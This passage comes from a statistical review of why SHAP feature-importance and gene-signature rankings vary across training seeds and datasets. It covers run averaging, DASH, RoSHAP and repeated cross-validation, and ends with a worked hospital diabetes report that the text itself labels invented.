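In *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, Kim (2009) removed one of these differences by combining eight datasets from the same measurement platform, 1,372 samples in total. Signatures developed on separate groups of 600 samples still shared only 17% of their genes on average. The overlap grew linearly with sample size. If it is roughly proportional, a 50% overlap would take about 1,800 samples, which fits an earlier estimate that a robust signature needs thousands.

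The predictions became consistent much sooner. With 300 samples, different signatures gave the same prediction for up to 95% of patients.

*A robust prognostic signature for hormone-positive node-negative breast cancer* (2013) found the same pattern when it compared a new 17-gene signature with three established ones. The new signature shared one gene each with the OncotypeDX and Veridex signatures and none with MammaPrint, yet it performed similarly. The study concluded that the problem has "many equivalent solutions."

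Signatures with similar overall accuracy can still disagree about individual patients. *A comprehensive analysis of prognostic signatures* (2008) compared nine signatures that were about equally accurate. All nine agreed on the likely outcome for only half of the samples. Nine signatures have more chances to disagree than two, so this figure is not directly comparable with Kim's 95%. If each of the nine independently differed from the usual prediction in 7.4% of cases, all nine would agree on half of the samples, and any two would agree on 86%. In practice, the disagreements are probably concentrated among borderline patients, whose predictions could depend on which signature is used.

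### Do different genes point to the same pathways?

Different gene lists may still reflect the same biology. A pathway is a group of genes that work together in a process such as cell division. Suppose a pathway contains 100 of 7,129 genes, and two top-20 lists each include five of them. A list of 20 genes picked at random would include an average of only 0.28 genes from the pathway, so both lists point clearly to it. But if each list's five pathway genes are a random draw from the 100, there is a 77% chance that the lists have none of them in common.

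Early breast cancer studies supported this idea. *Pathway analysis of gene signatures predicting metastasis of node-negative primary breast cancer* (2007) reported that many signatures developed from resampled data contained different genes but had similar functions and similar predictive power. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* (2008) compared two published signatures that shared only two genes. Each of 142 gene groups that earlier research had linked to cancer was overrepresented in both signatures.

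The same genes can belong to many of the 142 groups, so the groups are not separate findings. Drier and Domany (2011), in *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same Biological Processes?*, re-examined two leading signatures with a method that accounts for overlapping groups and the number of tests. They found significant agreement only on cell proliferation, the growth and division of cells.

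That agreement may not be very informative, because proliferation affects so many of the genes that predict survival. *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* (2008) identified 524 genes significantly linked to survival, and the activity of 71% of them closely followed that of proliferation genes. Many different lists drawn from these genes would predict outcomes similarly and point to proliferation.

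For each of 48 signatures, *Prognostic gene expression signatures of breast cancer* (2021) found substitute gene sets from other biological processes that predicted outcomes equally well. It concluded that none of the signatures has a sensible biological interpretation. This is too strong if it means that the genes have no role in the disease, since two processes can both matter and carry the same predictive information. But the finding shows that a signature's accuracy is poor evidence for the importance of the process its genes belong to.

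Pathway analysis doesn't seem to solve the problem in recent work on neural networks. When Claborne and colleagues looked for processes over-represented among the top molecules, the top ten processes tended to differ between training runs. They conclude that the instability extends to biological functions and isn't just due to equivalent molecules replacing one another.

A top-ten list of processes has the same weakness as a top-ten list of genes, though. The ten are chosen from thousands of processes, many of which are broader or narrower versions of each other. If one run's list includes "immune response" and another's has "response to virus" instead, the lists disagree even though the two processes are closely related. Measuring how much the processes' scores change, or grouping related processes first, would be a fairer test.

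Bontonou and colleagues compared methods instead of training runs and also found limited overlap in the biological processes. The 22 genes in their XGBoost model for breast tumours weren't significantly concentrated in any known process. A model that needs only a few genes from each pathway can predict very well but leave too little evidence to identify the pathways.

Researchers can use pathways as the model's inputs instead of looking for them after training. Abraham, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics*, proposed replacing individual genes with summaries of predefined gene sets. If 25 genes carry the same signal with independent noise, their average has a fifth as much noise as a single gene. A model also can't switch between genes in the same set, because it receives only their summary. However, the summary can hide a single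 gene that matters much more than the others, and overlapping sets can still swap ranks.

### Choosing genes for laboratory tests

Xiang and colleagues warn that unstable rankings are an unreliable basis for choosing individual genes for expensive laboratory tests. How much the instability matters depends on the purpose of the tests.

A diagnostic test needs a set of genes that predicts well in new patients. Another set may work just as well, but the laboratory can settle on one and validate it. The 2013 breast cancer study also grouped similar genes to find substitutes for those in its signature, which could be useful if a signature gene is difficult to measure.

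Unstable lists are a bigger problem when the goal is to find out which genes drive a disease. Suppose 20 genes are equally informative, and each run puts a random three of them at the top. If two laboratories each run the analysis once and test their top three genes, there is a 60% chance that they won't test any of the same genes, even if neither makes a mistake.

Many researchers keep only genes that models select repeatedly. *Mechanistically informed machine learning links non-canonical TCA cycle activity to Warburg metabolism* (2025), for example, calculated SHAP values only for genes selected in at least seven of ten cross-validation folds. In the cervical cancer study, that cutoff would keep nine of the 13 genes and drop HEXA, despite its high SHAP ranking. The cutoff is useful for removing genes that models select only occasionally. But any two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation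 share 89% of their samples, so passing the cutoff is only weak evidence that a gene would perform well in a new group of patients.

The rule can also discard important genes that have close substitutes. If half the models select one of two interchangeable genes and the rest select the other, both genes fail the 70% cutoff, even though every model needs one of them. Counting how often models select any gene from a group of similar ones avoids this. A laboratory could then test several genes from a group that appears consistently.

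Comparing the SHAP ranking with a simple statistical test for each gene also helps. Bontonou and colleagues found that a neural network was more accurate when trained on genes chosen by DESeq2, a standard test for differences in gene activity, than when trained on the genes that integrated gradients had ranked highest for that network. Such tests have no training seed, and they evaluate each gene separately, so a gene doesn't rank lower because a similar one is available. But their results can still change a lot when a single sample changes, as the coral data shows, and they miss genes that are informative only in combination with others.

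Disagreement between types of model is another warning sign, though it can be hard to interpret. *XOmiVAE-Inspired Transcriptomic Analysis of Chronic Pruritus of Unknown Origin*, a September 2026 study of unexplained chronic itching, identified a 201-gene signature and then ranked genes by SHAP with three other types of model. None of the top 100 genes from any of these models was in the signature. The paper describes this as the clearest sign that its gene-level findings may not be robust. With 15,000 measured genes, unrelated lists of these sizes would share only about 1.3 genes on average, so no overlap is close to what chance would produce. The other models therefore gave no support for testing those 201 genes before the rest.

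## Averaging over repeated runs and reporting which ranks hold

An average over many runs is less likely than a single run to put two features in the wrong order. The number of runs needed depends on how large the gap in importance between the two features is relative to the noise across runs, and even unlimited runs would settle the order only for the dataset at hand.

### How many runs an average needs

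Let $Y_1,\dots,Y_M$ be the difference in importance between two features in $M$ independent runs on the same dataset. Each difference has mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The variances of independent quantities add up, and dividing a sum by $M$ divides its variance by $M^2$, so the average difference $\bar Y$ has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{Var}(Y_m)=\frac{M\sigma^2}{M^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

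The noise falls to $\sigma/\sqrt M$ while the gap stays at $\Delta$. If the average roughly follows a normal distribution, it has the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$. To keep this at or below 5%, $\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma$ must be at least 1.645, because 5% of a standard normal distribution lies below −1.645. Squaring both sides gives

$$M\ \ge\ 1.645^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\ \approx\ 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

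| Gap-to-noise ratio | Chance that one run has the wrong order | Runs needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 271 |
| 0 | 0.50 | No number is enough |

The 5% is the chance that one average is wrong. At a ratio of 0.5, two analysts who each average 11 runs of their own will disagree about 9% of the time. They would need 16 runs each to bring that below 5%.

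An analyst doesn't know the ratio in advance. *The Attribution Impossibility*, which gives the same formula, suggests estimating it from five pilot runs. But an estimate from five runs has a standard error of at least 0.45. If the true ratio is 0.5, the estimate could easily be 0.95, which would require three runs, or 0.05, which would require more than a thousand. It is safer to keep adding runs and updating the estimate.

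The runs must also be independent. If every run uses the same random sample of 100 background rows, the error from that sample is the same each time and doesn't average out. When the noise in any two runs has correlation $r$, the variance of the average over $M$ runs is $\sigma^2\bigl(r+(1-r)/M\bigr)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single run. With $r=0.2$, averaging 25 runs only roughly halves the standard deviation, while averaging 25 independent runs would divide it by five.

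### One dataset, many runs

Bootstrap samples, like repeated splits, preserve chance patterns in the original dataset. Suppose a gene has no connection with leukaemia, but its average activity happens to differ by one standard deviation between the 47 ALL and 25 AML samples in the Golub data. Across bootstrap samples, the difference will centre on one, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, and will fall below a half in only about 2% of them, even though it would centre on zero in new patients.

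The variance formula makes the limit explicit. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation, between datasets, of the average gap that unlimited runs would give on each one. The average of $M$ runs on one dataset then has total variance

$$\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M},$$

and more runs reduce only the second term. Suppose $\Delta=0.02$, $\sigma=0.04$ and $\tau=0.03$. One run has the wrong order 34% of the time, an average of 25 runs 26%, and an average of unlimited runs 25%.

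The spread across bootstrap samples can approximate how much a single run would vary between samples of the same size from the same population, though less well when features far outnumber rows. Dividing that spread by $\sqrt M$ gives only the error of the average for this dataset, which can be tiny even when a new cohort would give a different ranking. Neither figure accounts for differences at other hospitals or laboratories, because the resamples contain only the original data.

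The crossed experiment in Caraker and colleagues' first-mover study shows this limit in simulated data. Averaging over models reduced the sum of squares due to the model seed by 86%, from 0.636 to 0.089. (The paper gives the reduction as 60%, which is the fall in the seed's share of the total.) The sum of squares due to the dataset fell by only 31%, from 0.588 to 0.405, which was 74% of the remaining variation.

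In *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, Williams and Schuler (2026) treat the dataset as fixed. They study predictions and estimates of treatment effects, not SHAP values, but the problem is similar. They train each model on a random subsample with its own random seed, then average the predictions. For outcomes between 0 and 1, their worst-case formula requires 320 models to ensure that two repetitions of the whole procedure differ by less than 0.1 at least 90% of the time.

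They also give a stopping rule that avoids the worst case. An analyst adds models until a confidence interval for the difference between two repetitions fits within a chosen tolerance. Applied to the gap between two features, with a 5% error limit and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the rule is to stop when

$$t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{2/M}\le\varepsilon,$$

where $t$ is the 97.5% point of the t-distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. With $\hat\sigma=0.04$ and a tolerance of 0.02, this takes 34 runs. The rule remains usable when the gap is close to zero, unlike the formula for $M$, because it asks for a precise estimate of the gap instead of a definite order.

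Tsai and colleagues' random forest gave stable rankings across seeds for both elite and university football matches, but they report limited transfer from one to the other.

### DASH

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) averages over retrained models. In its simplest form, which Caraker and colleagues analyse in *The Attribution Impossibility*, it trains $M$ models with different seeds and averages each feature's global importance. The first-mover study describes a longer procedure:

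1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree can use only 10% to 50% of the features.
2. Keep the models that perform almost as well as the best one on validation data. For the real datasets, this means within 5% of its score.
3. From these, select up to 30 models that use the features as differently as possible.
4. Explain the same held-out rows with each selected model, and average the SHAP values for each row and feature.

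The last step averages the signed values before taking absolute values, while the simple form takes absolute values first, and this can change the ranking. Suppose a useless feature's SHAP value for each row varies randomly between models, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. Its average absolute value is about 0.08 however many models there are, so it would outrank a feature that always contributes 0.05, whether positive or negative. If the analyst first averages the signed values over 25 models, the useless feature's importance falls to about 0.016. Signed averaging requires explaining the same rows every time, so it doesn't work when each split holds out different rows, unless every row is eventually held out equally often.

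DASH's elaborate model selection adds little stability. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 within groups of features, the average Spearman correlation between repetitions was 0.958 for a single tuned model. It was 0.977 for both DASH and 30 models that differed only in their seeds, and 0.976 for a random choice among the models that passed the performance filter. DASH's final average used fewer models, about 12 instead of 30, and DASH took 140 seconds compared with 234 for seed averaging.

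On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, DASH had a clearer advantage. With the split fixed, the correlation between repetitions was 0.38 for the best of 30 tuned models and 0.34 for the best of 200, so a longer search for one good model didn't help. Seed averaging raised the correlation to 0.86, and DASH raised it to 0.93.

DASH also changes which models the analyst explains. It restricts each tree to a small share of the features, which forces the models to spread importance across correlated features, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge. If an analyst normally lets each tree use every feature, the DASH average would describe models trained differently from the analyst's own.

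*The Attribution Impossibility* tested the simple form of averaging on simulated data with ten features. Averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Resampling the explained rows without retraining left the rate at 18.8%, because the noise came from the models.

The paper's summary says that 25 models reduce the flip rate below 1%. That figure may come from a different measure, since the relevant plot's caption describes the coefficient of variation of the importances. The 1% figure doesn't hold for worst perimeter and worst area, the most unstable pair in the breast cancer data.

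| Models averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 45% | 47% | 44% | 45% | 30% | 0% |

The last column shows zero because Caraker and colleagues had only 50 models, which gave them one average of 50 and no second one to compare it with. The zero therefore doesn't show that averaging 50 models gives a stable order. Drawing on the same 50 models also affects the 30%. If they compared one half of the 50 with the other, the pair's gap-to-noise ratio of 0.15 predicts a flip rate of 29%, close to what they measured. Two averages of 25 new models each would disagree about 35% of the time, and two averages of 50 new models about 25%. By the formula above, it would take about 120 models to reduce the chance that one average is wrong to 5%.

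Caraker and colleagues describe the mean as the best possible unbiased way to combine the runs, but their proof uses a formula for statistical information that holds for normally distributed importances. Other distributions can favour other methods. When the noise is normal, the median needs 57% more models to be as precise as the mean, but a few badly trained models hardly affect it. It could therefore be the better choice for models like the small neural network in the freight study, which occasionally ended training in a poor solution.

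### The pairwise Z-test

To decide which orders to report, Caraker and colleagues use the significance test described earlier, which divides the average gap between two features by its standard error to get $Z$. If $Z$ is below 1.96, they treat the two features as tied. Worst perimeter and worst area have a $Z$ of about 1.1 after 50 models, so they count as tied, even though Caraker and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that averaging has found the true order of these two features.

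Averaging can give the right order with fewer runs than the test needs to confirm it. At a gap-to-noise ratio of 0.5, the average of 11 runs gives the right order 95% of the time, but the test is significant only about 38% of the time. Raising that 38% to 80% takes about 32 runs.

The cutoff of 1.96 is too low for five models, the smallest number that Caraker and colleagues allow. With so few runs, the estimate of $\sigma$ is noisy, and the test statistic for two equally important features exceeds 1.96 about 12% of the time instead of 5%. The correct cutoff, from the t-distribution, is 2.78. The test also doesn't correct for the number of pairs. If all 30 features in the breast cancer data were equally important, a test with a 5% error rate would still rank one feature above the other in about 22 of the 435 pairs.

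To save computation, Caraker and colleagues propose starting with five models, going on to ten if any pair of features looks doubtful, and training 25 only for borderline cases. They estimate that this takes about 12 models per dataset on average. But the decision to stop at five relies on a quick screen of a single model, which compares how often its trees split on each feature. On the breast cancer data, 94% of the pairs the screen flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs, so the absence of flagged pairs is a poor reason to stop.

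### RoSHAP

RoSHAP, the method that Xiang and colleagues propose, ranks features by a score that rewards consistency as well as importance. In each round it draws a bootstrap sample of the rows, refits the model and explains the rows that the sample left out. It adds up each feature's absolute SHAP values over those rows to get a total, $U_j$, and after all the rounds it calculates

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}.$$

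Here $P_{0j}$ is the share of rounds in which $U_j$ is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the nonzero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all the totals. The fraction equals $m_j\times(m_j/s_j)$, which is the feature's typical importance times a signal-to-noise ratio.

This ranking differs from a ranking by average importance. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 scores 24. Even a weak feature can outrank a strong one if its importance varies little enough.

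The score also penalises features that have close substitutes. Suppose each round uses one of two interchangeable genes, chosen at random, and gives it a total of 10. Each gene has $P_0=0.5$, $m=10$ and $s=5$, so it scores 10. A third gene with a steady total of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 25, even though the first two together contribute twice as much in every round. The rounds in which a gene has a total of zero lower its score through both $P_0$ and $s$.

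Using totals instead of averages adds some noise because the number of left-out samples varies from one bootstrap sample to the next. With 72 samples, a bootstrap sample leaves out about 26 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6, and this alone makes every feature's total vary by about 10%.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, ten of which carried a signal. Each signal feature was zero in 30% of the rows, and the signals ranged from strong ($x_1$) to weak ($x_{10}$).

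| Analysis | Signals in the top 12 | Lowest rank of any signal |
|---|---|---|
| One run, ordinary SHAP | 4 | 670 |
| RoSHAP, 10 rounds | 8 | 317 |
| RoSHAP, 1,000 rounds | 8 | 85 |

The paper's text gives the count as four, though its results table puts a fifth signal in exactly 12th place. Ten rounds did as well as 1,000 at the top of the ranking, and the extra rounds mainly helped with the weakest signals.

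The single run may have been unusually bad. It ranked $x_1$, the strongest signal, 669th, with an importance of zero. Yet $x_1$ had a nonzero total in all 1,000 bootstrap rounds, which suggests that a comparable model would give it zero importance less than about 0.3% of the time. Xiang and colleagues say they used the same model settings throughout, so the difference is hard to explain. They also didn't compare RoSHAP with a plain average of the same rounds, so the simulation doesn't show whether the improvement comes from the RoSHAP score or from repetition.

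To justify using few rounds, they prove that $U_j$ approaches a normal distribution as the number of rows grows. The proof assumes that a feature's SHAP values in different rows are independent. But all the SHAP values in a round come from one model, and if that model doesn't use a feature, the feature's SHAP values are zero in every row. In their own results, the signal $x_9$ had a total of zero in 37% of the rounds, each of which covered about 221 rows. If the rows were independent, each row's value would need a 99.5% chance of being zero to produce that many rounds with a total of zero.

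Dependence between rows also makes the totals noisier than the paper's variance formula implies. If the absolute SHAP values of each pair of rows have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of a total over 221 rows is 23 times what it would be for independent rows. RoSHAP avoids this error by estimating $s_j$ directly from the rounds, but ten rounds give only a rough estimate. Even with normally distributed totals, the estimate of $s_j$ has a standard error of about 24%, and $P_0$ can change only in steps of 10 percentage points.

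The proof also requires that no small group of rows dominate the variance. Xiang and colleagues report that this condition fails on the Golub data, the kind of dataset that motivated the method, so the shortcut can't be used there. They instead used 500 rounds and made no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

Every model also used the same fixed seed, and Xiang and colleagues leave randomness in the model to future work. With a fixed seed, each tree may get the same random 60% of the genes in every round, so a gene missing from the first few trees would be at a disadvantage in all 500 rounds. Drawing a new seed for each round would fix this without extra computation.

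The method also has an optional step that screens the features before the first bootstrap sample. If that step uses the outcome, it should be part of every round. Otherwise, the left-out rows influence which features the models can use, and the results don't include the variation from screening.

### Repeated cross-validation and selection frequency

Repeated nested cross-validation builds on the cross-validation described earlier, in which each row is explained by a model that did not train on it. In each fold, the analyst chooses settings such as tree depth by running an inner cross-validation on only the training rows. After the last fold, the analyst repeats the whole procedure with new folds and a new training seed.

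Five-fold cross-validation trains each model on 80% of the distinct rows, compared with about 63% for the bootstrap, so its models are closer to one trained on all the data. But the folds within a repetition aren't independent, because their held-out sets never overlap. $M$ in the variance formula should therefore be the number of repetitions, so ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation count as 10 runs, not 50.

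In *A fusion-based multiomics classification approach for enhanced gene discovery*, Dwivedi, Mahbod and colleagues (2026) looked for genes that distinguish two types of lung cancer, using gene activity and gene copy number from 988 samples. They scored the genes with ReliefF, which compares each sample with its nearest neighbours, instead of SHAP. For each type of data, they added up the scores over five folds and repeated this with five seeds, which gave ten ranked lists in total. They then intersected the top genes, which left 47, and validated their approach on 337 samples from a separate research programme.

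Keeping only the genes that appear on every list is a very strict rule. If a gene has a 90% chance of making each of ten lists, and the lists are independent, it makes all ten only 35% of the time. Going from five seeds to ten would therefore remove more genes, even if the data stayed the same.

Selection frequency, the share of runs in which a feature makes the top $k$, is less strict and doesn't systematically fall as the number of runs grows. With 50 independent runs, a frequency of 70% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. But features with the same frequency can have very different ranks. In the credit-default study, the amount paid in August made the top five in about half of the models and never ranked below ninth. A feature that alternated between first and fortieth place could have the same frequency. Reporting the range of ranks alongside the frequency distinguishes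 the two cases.

An average rank is harder to interpret when models leave out most features. In the earlier example, a gene fell from third to about 7,200th when a similar gene replaced it. If that happens in 10% of runs, the gene's average rank is about 723rd. Its median rank is still third, and its average importance falls by only about a tenth, so either is a better summary.

### Explaining the deployed model

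An average over retrained models describes the training procedure, but an organisation usually deploys one model. If the runs produce $2a+b$ and $a+2b$ equally often, their average gives $a$ and $b$ equal weight. If a bank has deployed $2a+b$, however, its model responds twice as strongly to $a$ as to $b$. To debug that model or explain one of its decisions, the bank needs that model's own SHAP values, even if another seed would have produced very different ones.

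Caraker and colleagues accept this distinction, and for debugging they recommend giving the single model's SHAP values with a warning about instability. Their advice on loan rejections is less consistent with it. If income and debt-to-income ratio swap ranks between seeds, they suggest telling the applicant that the two are jointly the main reasons. But the model that made the decision might have relied almost entirely on income, in which case the explanation would be false.

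The sum of the SHAP values of correlated features can be both stable and accurate for the deployed model. For the applicant with $a=b=1$, the SHAP values are (2, 1) in one model and (1, 2) in the other, but their sum is 3 in both. To compute the group's global importance, the analyst should add the signed values within each row before taking absolute values, since opposite contributions may cancel. In the network-intrusion data from *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, the entropy features as a group kept a similar place in the ranking across folds, though their order within the group varied.

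When features are ranked by group total, a group of ten weak features can outrank a single strong feature just because it has more members, so the report should list each group's members and the rule used to form the groups.

Another solution is to deploy a model that averages the outputs of the individual models, as a random forest averages its trees. Its SHAP values are exactly the average of the individual models' signed SHAP values, provided they are all computed for the same rows with the same background data. The explanation then depends less on the seed and is faithful to the model in use. However, the organisation has to run several models for every prediction. The outputs must also be averaged on the same scale as the SHAP values. For example, if the SHAP values explain log-odds, the deployed model should average log-odds, not probabilities.

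Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, also favour averaging the models first, but for a different reason. They want to estimate how important each feature is in the real world, using measures based on prediction error. One such measure, LOCO, is the increase in error when a model lacks the feature. Averaging the LOCO scores of inaccurate models reduces their variance but keeps the bias from the models' errors, whereas averaging the predictions makes the model itself more accurate.

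For squared error, they show that explaining an average of $B$ models multiplies the main part of the importance error by

$$r+\frac{1-r}{B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the models' predictions. With ten models and a correlation of 0.8, this reduces the error by only 18%, so the benefit depends on having models that make different mistakes. In a study of 46,382 people from the UK Biobank, an average of ten LightGBM models explained 62% of the variance in body mass index, compared with 54% for the individual models. Several proteins with a known role in metabolism had clearer importance scores in the averaged model.

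These results don't carry over directly to SHAP, which doesn't use the true outcomes. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the models share, or a bias toward certain features that comes from the type of model. In the freight study, Balfaqih and Arief found that the leading features differed substantially between model types even after averaging over 20 seeds, although the types' accuracies were within four percentage points of one another.

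### A worked report

Suppose a hospital has data on 800 patients and uses boosted trees to predict diabetes from six features. An analyst repeats five-fold cross-validation 30 times. Each repetition gives one global importance per feature, averaged over all 800 patients. The figures below are invented.

| Feature | Mean importance | Standard deviation | Rank interval | In the top three | Importance in the deployed model |
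|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.45 | 0.020 | 1 | 30 of 30 | 0.44 |
| Waist size | 0.19 | 0.045 | 2–3 | 24 of 30 | 0.25 |
| Body mass index | 0.17 | 0.045 | 2–4 | 20 of 30 | 0.11 |
| Age | 0.15 | 0.020 | 3–4 | 16 of 30 | 0.15 |
| Blood pressure | 0.06 | 0.020 | 5–6 | 0 of 30 | 0.06 |
| Smoking | 0.05 | 0.020 | 5–6 | 0 of 30 | 0.05 |

The rank intervals use Neuhof and Benjamini's construction, described earlier, with repetitions in place of explained rows. With 15 pairs and an overall error rate of 5%, a mean difference must exceed about 3.2 times its standard error to count as significant.

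Waist size ranks significantly above age, with a ratio of 4.4. Body mass index doesn't differ significantly from waist size, or from age, where the ratio is 2.2. Ties of this kind don't sort features into separate groups, because body mass index ties with two features that differ from each other. The intervals can show this, unlike a single list of tied ranks.

The intervals show the uncertainty in the average ranking for these 800 patients, and almost any of them would shrink to a single rank with enough repetitions. The top-three counts estimate how likely a feature is to reach the top three in one new run, and adding repetitions doesn't systematically move them towards 0% or 100% of runs. This difference is a good reason to report both, and to fix the number of repetitions or the stopping rule in advance. Williams and Schuler warn that a researcher can rerun an analysis with new seeds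 until it gives the desired result. A researcher could do the same with a SHAP ranking.

The written summary could then read:

> The hospital trained boosted trees on 800 of its patients. Across 30 repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, the analysis varied the folds, the training seed and the tree depth. It explained each patient with a model that had not trained on that patient, using the model's training rows as background data. Glucose ranked first. Waist size and body mass index, which have a correlation of 0.88, had no clear order, but together they have an importance of 0.35 and ranked second in every repetition. Age ranked below waist size but was not clearly different from body mass index. Blood pressure and smoking tied for fifth place. The deployed model relies more on waist size (0.25) than on body mass index (0.11), but retraining could reverse this. The rank intervals apply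 to these patients and this training procedure. The analysis did not vary the type of model, the list of features or the treatment of missing values, and it included no patients from other hospitals.
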